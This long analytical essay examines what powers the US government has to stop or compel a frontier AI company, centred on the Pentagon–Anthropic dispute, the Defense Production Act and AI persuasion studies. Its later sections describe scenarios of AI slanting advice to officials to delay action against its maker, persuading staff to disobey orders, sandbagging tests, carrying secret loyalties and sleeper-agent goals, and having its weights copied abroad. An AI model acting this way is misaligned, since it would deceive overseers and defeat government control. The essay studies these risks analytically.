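Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court had not ruled on the request.

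For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. A defence contractor has to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells it to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Within a month, the courts stopped the measure that could have cut off Anthropic's compute, but they have left in place one under which it loses a large customer and some of that customer's suppliers.

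### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth never carried out his other threat. The Defense Production Act of 1950 had seven titles, and Congress let four of them lapse in 1953.

| Title | What it lets the president do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Make companies accept defence orders and fill them first; allocate materials, services and facilities | Congress renews it periodically |
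| II | Requisition equipment and materials, and take property | Lapsed in 1953 |
| III | Expand production with loans, purchases and equipment | Congress renews it periodically |
| IV, V and VI | Control prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control credit | Lapsed in 1953 |
| VII | Demand information from companies, among other general powers | Congress renews most of it periodically |

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used Title VII to make frontier developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

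To get Claude without the restrictions, the department would have used Title I to place an order that Anthropic had to accept, on terms that left out the two limits. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or orders something the supplier does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that both exceptions applied. The government could have replied that it wanted the same Claude it already had, with two sentences removed from the contract.

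That reply fails if the department wants a model retrained to stop refusing, because no such model exists yet. Title I also excludes contracts of employment, so the government cannot use it to make an engineer do the retraining. The penalty for wilfully disobeying a Title I order is at most a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, far less than the 20 years in prison for violating the June export order. The government would do better to ask a judge for an injunction, because the company could then face daily contempt fines if it disobeyed.

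### Truman and the steel mills

A president who cannot get what he wants with an order might try to take over the company, but a court can block the takeover. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills hours before a planned strike. The companies' presidents kept running the mills for the government. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that the seizure was illegal.

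Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress. No statute authorised Truman's seizure of the mills, and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947. Black also held that command of the armed forces does not let a president take private property at home to keep production going. The requisition powers in Title II were still in force, but the government said they were too slow and cumbersome for the crisis. Truman returned the mills on the day of the ruling.

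In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he defies its will. A president who seized a frontier developer today would be in a weak legal position, because Congress has let the main requisition power lapse.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, lets the president take over the plant of a company that refuses a compulsory order for "articles or materials" the armed forces need. It is unsettled whether a trained model is an article, or whether a data center owned by someone else counts as the company's plant. A president might use the law anyway, and the steel companies waited eight weeks for the Supreme Court to rule against the 1952 seizure of their mills. In a dispute over AI, that might be long enough for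 the government to copy the model weights.

### Coercion that ruins the company

jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier developer, uses an imagined escalation between the government and Anthropic to argue that even a lawful takeover might leave the government with little.

In one scenario, the government first forces the company to hand over an existing model, which rivals overtake within a quarter. The government then obtains the newest model, which refuses some military requests because of how Anthropic trained it. After a legal fight, the company has to produce a version without the refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual because staff have stopped working late and started writing everything down to protect themselves.

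Three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and their teams need reorganising. Investors worry that the state could take the company's technology, so its valuation falls, and it struggles to raise the money it has promised to spend on compute. The government can't let it fail, because the largest cloud companies depend on that spending, so it guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which slows research further. Customers leave for better models, and the state ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

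Each step is plausible, and the OpenAI staff's threat to resign in 2023 is good evidence that employees can act this way. But the actual dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has not followed this path. Nine months after the blacklisting, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq in the largest share sale ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors evidently did not think the Pentagon could ruin it. The share sale is only a partial test, because a judge had blocked the worst of the measures and nobody had made Anthropic retrain its model.

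The argument also depends on the company's loss being a loss for the country. But staff who leave one American developer can join another, where the government would still have power over them. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The country would lose much more if foreign researchers went home or if investors became wary of every developer, and jhallard expects that investors will.

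It would also take time for the country to lose its lead. jhallard put that lead over Chinese developers at about seven months in early 2026. If a takeover slowed American progress to a fraction *s* of its normal speed while Chinese progress continued as before, the lead would be gone after

7 ÷ (1 − *s*) months.

If a company under state control worked at half speed, an American lead of seven months would last 14 months, and at three-quarters speed it would last 28. These figures assume that the company is the only American one at the frontier. If several others kept working normally, the lead might not shrink at all.

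jhallard also concedes that automation weakens the argument. A company that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one run by 15 executives with automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor. A patient government could therefore wait until the staff mattered less.

The thought experiment is about a government that wants a working laboratory. Most of the drawbacks it describes reduce the laboratory's output, which would not bother a government that only wanted to halt a dangerous project. Demoralised staff and nervous investors would help it do that.

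### What the government would lose

A government that stops a company also loses whatever it was getting from that company. The military relied heavily on Claude to choose targets in Iran, through a system made by the data company Palantir, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The newspaper says Claude enabled strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a claim that outsiders cannot check. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic, which makes Claude, a supply chain risk, but removing Claude at once in March would have disrupted the war.

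That dependence protected Anthropic for some months. By June the department said it had moved most of its AI work elsewhere, and its deadline for ending the rest was 30 September. In November, Michael said the department no longer used Claude for war or supply-chain work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A developer whose model was far better than any other would be much harder to replace. NASA and the National Security Agency were reportedly starting to use Mythos in April, while the government was defending the blacklisting in court.

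The government would lose little tax at first. If Anthropic's staff earned the average of $600,000 assumed earlier and paid 37% of it in federal income tax, the Treasury would receive about $1.2 billion a year from them, out of more than $5 trillion in total revenue. Tax on share sales matters more, because the federal rate on long-term gains is up to 23.8%. Each $100 billion of gains that staff and investors realised could bring in nearly $24 billion, and a crash in the share price would wipe out much of that.

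The largest of these costs is lost economic growth. Froman put American firms' planned AI investment for 2026 at $650 billion or more, around 2% of the country's annual output, although part of it pays for imported chips. Stopping one developer for a few weeks would hardly affect that investment. Closing it permanently would leave landlords and lenders with hundreds of billions of dollars in broken leases, and they would press officials to reverse the decision.

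### Whether officials want to act

Officials' attitudes to Anthropic changed quickly in 2026. On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

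The accord gives the government no new power over any of the six companies. It matters here mainly as a political restraint, because a president who has publicly accepted the companies' promises to police themselves would have to explain why he was shutting one down. On the day he signed it, he also vowed never to "stifle" AI. He could still change his mind, since in February he had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs".

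Anthropic's shareholders are now another reason for officials to hesitate. On 20 November, the day after its shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. The shares were already falling towards their offer price. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained about the timing, though he is a critic of the AI industry. As more pension funds and small investors buy the shares, an attack on the company will annoy more voters.

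### Stopping a company and running one

The Pentagon began asking Anthropic in autumn 2025 to let the military use Claude without restrictions. It then threatened the company, blacklisted it and fought it in two courts, but by December 2026 it still did not have unrestricted use. The June export order, by contrast, took effect the evening it was issued.

Stopping an AI company's work is easier than running the company, mostly because of what each requires. To stop work, officials need somebody who can cut the power, close the accounts or shut down the machines, and who doesn't have to understand AI. Officials can also easily tell if the attempt has failed, at least if they know which site to watch. To run the company, the government needs hundreds of specialists to keep making good decisions that officials cannot judge. A court-appointed receiver would have the same problem. The steel seizure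 was simpler, because the existing managers kept running the mills and everybody knew what steel the country needed.

The law is also better suited to stopping a company's work than to compelling it. Daily fines can make a company halt a particular activity, but neither a judge nor the Defense Production Act can make researchers do good work.

A long stop, however, causes some of the damage that jhallard describes. Researchers might wait a few weeks for a laboratory to reopen, but after several months many would have taken other jobs, and the company would be much harder to restart. A government that wanted to use the company's AI later would have to decide fairly quickly whether to let the work resume.

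## Whether AI persuasion could stop officials from acting

A government needs people to use any of the powers described so far. Someone has to sign the order, engineers, bankers or police officers have to carry it out, and judges have to let it stand. If a company's AI could change enough of their minds, the company could keep its electricity, chips and money without finding a substitute for any of them.

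The argument that a company with superhuman AI could persuade the necessary people to refuse a government order has two premises. An order fails if someone whose cooperation it needs refuses, and AI can persuade people better than skilled humans can. Experiments support the second premise well, at least for short text conversations. But the AI would also have to reach those particular people before they act, persuade them to refuse to do their jobs, and keep them refusing for as long as the company depends on others. How hard this is depends on whether the target is a voter, a leader, a judge or someone who carries out orders.

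### AI against champion debaters

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 paid participants recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either a human or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

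| Human persuaders | Number | Shift against the control group, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. Even so, the best individual debater scored an estimated 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9.

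AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. A lobbyist who uses AI to prepare for a meeting with a minister still has to talk at human speed, so he would probably lose much of this advantage.

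In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with an AI to get donations for the charity. Participants could give away any part of a real £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, about three times as much. An official who refuses an order risks far more than the £1 that participants could give away.

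A change of opinion is also a poor guide to what someone will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but that the AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

### How far the effect could grow, and how long it lasts

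An earlier experiment suggests how much more persuasive AI could become. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They estimated that training a model with ten times more compute would add 1.6 points to its effect, and 100 times more would add 3.2. Changes to the later stages of training mattered more, since two versions of the same OpenAI model differed by 3.5 points. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

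These figures come from 2025 models, and extrapolating from them to superhuman AI is risky. The figures are more consistent with steady gains than with an AI that can talk anyone into anything. The same researchers mention that there may be psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded.

In that study, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained a month later. Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted their own participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its participants got a new £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

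The short run could last for months or years, so it matters that the effect of persuasion fades. An official whom the AI talked out of signing an order in March can sign it in June. Fading would matter much less if the company only had to stop the order for a day.

### Voters

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, researchers instructed chatbots to argue for one of the two main candidates in a national election. Participants included more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles (*Voters can be rapidly swayed by AI chatbots*, 2025). A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. About one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles switched to the chatbot's candidate (Myers and Rosenbluth, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift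 political opinions, studies find*, 2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, told AFP that voting intentions are not the same as votes (*AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*).

The researchers paid these people to listen, but a campaign has to reach voters before it can persuade them, as Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their two experiments, with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, but that campaigns could not easily reach enough people with chatbots. Their cost estimate is probably out of date, because the chatbots they used are now old and the *Nature* study found AI about four times as persuasive as television advertisements,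 but the problem of reaching people remains.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters and offer to answer questions. Just over 10,000 replied, or less than 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Nobody measured how many changed their minds, but if one in ten of those who replied did, the campaign gained about 1,000 votes in a race that its candidate won easily.

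Voters already come to a frontier developer's chatbot, so the developer wouldn't need to text strangers. Researchers at Yale watched about 2,500 regular chatbot users look for information before the November 2026 elections, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026). The newspaper also cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information. If all of them had used one company's chatbot, and it had switched 4% to 10% of them, it would have moved 0.3% to 0.8% of adults, which could decide a close race.

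AI companies train their chatbots not to campaign, but this restraint depends on the company. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 12,988 people in which four models argued for the assigned side every time.

Elections also come too rarely to stop an order that takes effect in hours. They have more effect on slower powers, such as permits and grid connections, which a new governor can tighten or relax. Although about half of American adults now use chatbots, voters approved nearly every data center moratorium on the ballot in November.

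### Leaders and judges

Leaders are the most valuable targets for AI persuasion because there are so few of them. An AI might have prevented Lutnick's June letter or Governor Abbott's pause on Texas grid connections by changing one man's mind.

But leaders constantly hear from people who want the opposite. Officials heard from both Amazon and Anthropic over the June order, for example. Only one side spoke in the experiments, whereas in a real dispute, rivals and government departments would have their own persuasive AI, even if it was weaker. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies, and it became at least as persuasive as a much larger OpenAI model. A leader may also have reasons for acting that arguments wouldn't change, such as a promise to voters or a personal grudge.

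Judges are harder to reach in private, because ethics rules generally forbid them to discuss a pending case with only one side. They read briefs from both sides, and each side's lawyers look for false claims in the other's brief. Federal appeals courts normally limit a main brief to 13,000 words, which restricts the volume of material that made AI persuasive in the experiments. Three judges usually decide an appeal, so persuading one is not enough.

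A judge's staff may be easier to influence. In 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors after their staff used AI tools to help draft them. A company whose model helped a clerk summarise the arguments would have some influence over the ruling without contacting the judge.

### People who carry out orders

The people who carry out a government's orders can defeat it by refusing. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. But large parts of the army and the public also opposed the plotters.

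When only a few people refuse, the government can usually find someone else to do the job. On 20 October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third in line carried out the order that evening. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples. A judge jailed her for contempt, and her deputies began issuing the licences the next day. Some powers may not depend on anyone who could be persuaded. Large banks use software to enforce the sanctions list, so a clerk who sympathised with the company could do little to help it.

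The experiments give a few rates at which AI changes people's minds completely. The highest is in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), in which 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT. Of the participants who held the belief firmly and were not warned about the chatbot, 34% gave it up.

Suppose a government has four separate ways to stop a company, each of which needs five people to cooperate, and AI makes each person refuse with probability *p*. The AI then blocks all four with probability

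[1 − (1 − *p*)^5]^4.

If the government can make one replacement for each person who refuses, and the replacement is just as easy to persuade, *p* becomes *p*².

| Chance that AI makes each person refuse | All four blocked, no replacements | All four blocked, one replacement each |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (American voters who switched) | 0.1% | Almost zero |
| 10% (Canadian and Polish voters who switched) | 3% | Almost zero |
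| 34% (economic beliefs given up) | 59% | 4% |
| 70% (hypothetical) | 99% | 87% |

The first three rates are probably too high for this purpose, because people risk nothing by changing their opinion in a survey, while an official who refuses an order can lose their job. But the four ways are rarely independent. If one president has to approve all of them, the company's chance of stopping them is its chance of persuading him, and nobody can replace him.

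### When people know the AI has a motive

Participants in most of these experiments had no particular reason to distrust the AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans and warned some of them briefly that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the AI's persuasive effect. Also telling people which way the AI would argue made no significant further difference. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

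DiGiuseppe and Robison told some of their participants that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. This reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and participants who received the strongest warning wrote and argued more. About 22% of those who held their belief firmly still gave it up.

Warnings help, but people who know the AI may be biased still change their minds. An official about to act against a company would have more reason to be suspicious than either warning gave, because the AI would belong to that company.

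A persuasion campaign would also be hard to keep secret. In the example above, the AI has to approach 20 people. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If the AI also has to persuade 20 replacements, the chance rises to 87%.

A company would face severe consequences if its AI were caught trying to persuade officials to disobey. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic on weak evidence, and proof of such persuasion would give the government a much better case and courts and Congress less reason to protect the company. Officials could first cut off the chatbot's service, then use the government's powers over buildings and people.

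### Private conversations and official advice

A 14-minute chat with a stranger may be a poor model of how well a trusted assistant could persuade someone. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) describes a West Virginia man who told ChatGPT his political principles and spent hours going through his ballot with it. He also uses it for meal planning and job hunting. An official with similar habits would give an AI many chances to influence him in private.

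Repeated conversations could offset fading. Suppose an official discusses a subject with the assistant once a month, each conversation shifts his view by 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. The total shift would eventually level off at about 21.5 points right after each conversation and 8.6 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and Hackenburg and colleagues list whether it does among the questions for future research.

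Personal information has so far added surprisingly little to AI's persuasiveness. In the 2025 study, giving the AI information about participants added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, the first study used only participants' stated opinions and some basic facts about them, and an assistant that has helped someone with their work and worries for two years knows far more.

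The more serious possibility is that officials ask the company's AI what to do. People are more open to an opposing view from an AI than from a person because they consider the AI well informed and objective, according to research described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that police, auditors and the military may come to need AI to protect them from other AI, and could come to rely on one company for it.

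An AI adviser could delay officials without persuading anyone to disobey. If an official asked whether he could lawfully cut off a data center, the AI could stress the legal risks, leave out the fastest option or recommend waiting for another study. Each answer might be defensible, and a delay of a few weeks could give the company all the time it needed.

Officials would also have trouble telling a slanted answer from an ordinary mistake. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes tests by a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, in which Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three questions about voting. Anthropic replied that some safeguards might have been inactive because of how the group ran part of its tests. If an adviser often makes accidental errors, deliberate ones could go unnoticed for a long time.

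A government can protect itself by asking several companies' models the same question and employing lawyers and engineers who can answer it without using the models. The Pentagon said it had moved most of its AI work off Anthropic's models within four months of the blacklisting. This protection weakens if one company's model becomes so much better than the rest that officials stop trusting the alternatives.

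### What would show that the threat is real

A convincing experiment would test people who hold the relevant jobs, such as civil servants, grid operators or bank compliance staff. They would receive a realistic order against a company, know that the AI urging them to refuse belonged to that company, and hear from someone arguing the other side. The researchers would record whether they carried out the order when refusing brought some penalty, and would repeat the test weeks later. If around 70% still refused, a government could not rely on replacing them. If fewer than 10% refused, persuasion of staff would be a minor problem for the government, and the company would be left trying to persuade the few leaders whom nobody can replace.

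Testing the effect of AI advice on officials would matter at least as much. Researchers could give half of a group of officials an assistant with hidden instructions to discourage action against its maker, and give the other half an ordinary assistant. The threat would be real if the first group recommended action much less often and neither they nor their colleagues noticed anything wrong. This would be worrying even if the AI could not persuade anyone to disobey an order, because the order would never reach the people who carry it out.

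## Whether superhuman AI would weaken these powers in the short run

Persuading officials is only one way a company with superhuman AI might keep its electricity, chips and money. It might also build substitutes for them, hide what it was doing, or make officials so dependent on its AI that they would not dare cut it off. All of these are ways to gain time, so one test covers them. Suppose a company starts preparing a substitute for something the state could withhold. The state's power holds if

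time to notice + delay before effect < replacement time.

A power remains effective if the government can notice the company's preparations, issue an order and carry it out before the company has a substitute. Control over grid power easily meets this condition. A utility can disconnect a site in minutes, while a company that wants its own gas plant may wait more than five years for large turbines, so officials could take years to notice. Control over model weights does not meet it, because a fast connection can send a copy abroad in less than three minutes. If the company prepares nothing until the order arrives, the government only needs to act faster than the company can find a substitute.

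Superhuman AI could help the company by inventing a quicker substitute, concealing the preparations, or disrupting the people and computers that carry out the order.

### Why little might change at first

Most of what the company needs is physical. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note that a company can use better software in its research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The group, which includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and regulation all take time.

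Suppose a gas plant takes 60 months to replace, and design, planning and paperwork account for half of that. An AI that did this work instantly would cut the replacement time to 30 months, but the state's order would still take effect in minutes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expects very rapid progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that once AI inside data centers matches humans, the main obstacle to its influence becomes physical embodiment and infrastructure, though he expects a radical economic transformation to overcome that obstacle quickly. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that nobody meaningfully regulates the AI races, so the only constraints are financial and physical. But most of a host government's power is over those constraints.

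A government also has several enforcers who can act separately. A cloud host, a utility, a pipeline company and a bank can each do serious damage to an AI company, and a technician can open a circuit breaker by hand. *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* objects to treating the future of AI as a game between companies, with governments in the background. A winning company that wanted to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would have to control every government on Earth, and the essay questions why governments would allow that. But governments can refuse only if they notice in time. The June order followed a warning from Amazon about a model already on sale. If only a company's own staff used a model, there might be no such warning.

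Officials do not have to wait for proof, as the June order showed. A government that thought an escape would be a thousand times as harmful as a two-week pause could justify the pause if it put the chance of an escape at one in a thousand. However, a government that acted on such odds would order many pauses, and judges and investors would soon stop tolerating them.

Finally, officials can check the company's AI against its rivals' models, as long as the rivals are close behind. In May 2026, even freely available models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, according to an estimate cited by Chan and colleagues.

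### How quickly a lead could grow

A software intelligence explosion could leave those rival models far behind. Researchers who study this possibility often use the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times a company's AI workforce doubles when its total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, but fades if *r* is below 1 because new ideas get harder to find.

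An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range once AI did all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would then have a lead of roughly two and a half years of progress at today's pace, even if the rival followed the same path.

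Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is less confident. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of that research a given stock of compute can produce. Capability gains alone would not be enough for an explosion, because the company would spread the same chips over more tasks, and neither would efficiency gains alone, because the tasks that only humans can do would limit progress. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations, including none of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

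A value just above 1 matters less than it might seem. In the simplest version of these models, the time the pace takes to rise tenfold is proportional to

*r* ÷ (*r* − 1).

This is 3 when *r* is 1.5 and about 15 when *r* is 1.07. If Chan and colleagues' year and a half corresponds to an *r* of about 1.5, the same speed-up would take seven or eight years at 1.07. The comparison is rough, because AI never does quite all the research in Tadepalli's model. But officials would have far longer to react at the lower value.

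Present systems do not seem to have reached the threshold. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply three effects around the loop from better AI to better research and back. They put the return to research at about 1, and estimate that a given proportional gain in algorithms raises capability about 6.5 times as much. Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if

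1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1,

where *e* is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. The threshold is about 15% per point.

Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and its models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated it. To reach 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. But the return seems to be growing with newer models. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that the calibration is "very loose" and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

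Physical limits could slow an intelligence explosion even above the threshold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the generation time, which is how long one round of the feedback loop takes. Growth can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero, and he expects very fast growth to end when the generation time can shrink no further. Training runs can now take three months or more. If every generation needed a three-month run, a year and a half would allow at most six generations. Companies could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run.

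The second limit is compute for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated whether more researchers can make up for scarce chips. One of their two models suggests that they can, but the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, suggests that they can't.

All these estimates describe progress on a fixed stock of chips. A company would therefore still depend on the buildings that house its chips during a software explosion, and a government could stop the explosion by cutting their power. The explosion would mainly weaken slower powers, such as permits and limits on new chips, because the company would need less from outside to keep improving. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham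 and colleagues. Such cancellations would restrain an explosion only if it still needed more compute.

### Depending on one company for protection

Ajeya Cotra argued on Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that the top AI companies are within a few months of each other, but that if one automated its research first, its AI might become too strong for ordinary institutions or rival AI to defend against. Police and armed forces would then rely entirely on that company. Cotra writes that "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude." If the AI obeyed the chief executive rather than the normal chain of command, the company would control much of the state from within. The company could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

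The Pentagon's difficulty in dropping Claude during the war in Iran partly supports the argument. But the Pentagon could keep using the copies it had installed, so a government that cut off its supplier would keep the protection it already had and lose only the newest version.

An older version would still be enough against most enemies. If one company is far ahead of everyone else, its model from last month might beat anything foreign states or criminals have. The government would need the newest model only against someone with a comparable one, which in Cotra's scenario means the company itself. Depending on the company is therefore dangerous mainly if it is willing to threaten its own government, or if someone steals its latest model.

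An AI company would need time to build its own weapons. It would also need factories, materials and somewhere to test the weapons, and officials would have a good chance of seeing them. Digital attacks are the exception, because they need only computers.

Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and training models to obey the law instead of the company. Selling internal models would prevent a secret gap between internal and public models, and would give officials the same tools as the company they oversee. But it would also put the most dangerous models on the market, and the June dispute shows how little US officials want that. Training models to obey the law would avoid this problem, though someone would have to judge what the law required in a dispute between the company and the state. Both rules would need an outside body to check compliance.

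### Hidden capabilities and loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. Two of the mechanisms it describes would make it harder for a government to notice what a company was doing.

Executives' exclusive access to the best models could weaken these powers. Today many employees of a frontier developer use its best model before the public gets a restricted version. As models become more dangerous, the company may let fewer people use them, while the chief executive demands unrestricted use. Once AI does the research, executives may also need fewer researchers who could raise an alarm. Executives could also tell a model to perform badly in official tests. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not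 specify what to report.

The other is secret loyalty. An executive could have a company's AI train its successors to serve him while appearing to serve their users, and each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next. If a government then bought the models for its ministries and armed forces, they would secretly be working for the executive. They might delay an order, leave a suspicious electricity contract out of a summary, or warn the company about a planned raid.

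Researchers have trained simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until some condition triggers it. But in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and planting it in a major model without colleagues noticing would have been very difficult. Forethought argues that more capable AI will make it much easier to plant hidden goals unnoticed. It recommends that auditors see the training data and code, and that governments develop military systems with AI from several independent suppliers. If one supplier were far ahead, its own AI might be the only one good enough to audit its models.

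In the short run, the larger obstacle for the company is that many of the government's powers over it do not yet depend on AI. A disloyal AI assistant at the Treasury could not stop a utility from disconnecting a site or police officers from making an arrest. The argument that superhuman AI would weaken these powers would be much stronger if governments automated those jobs.

AI could also strengthen the state. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they barely use because they lack staff. With capable AI, the Texas environmental regulator could probably have picked out the data center permits in an afternoon instead of shutting down its filing system. A president who gave orders to obedient AI systems would also need fewer officials to cooperate, which is one of the dangers Forethought worries about most.

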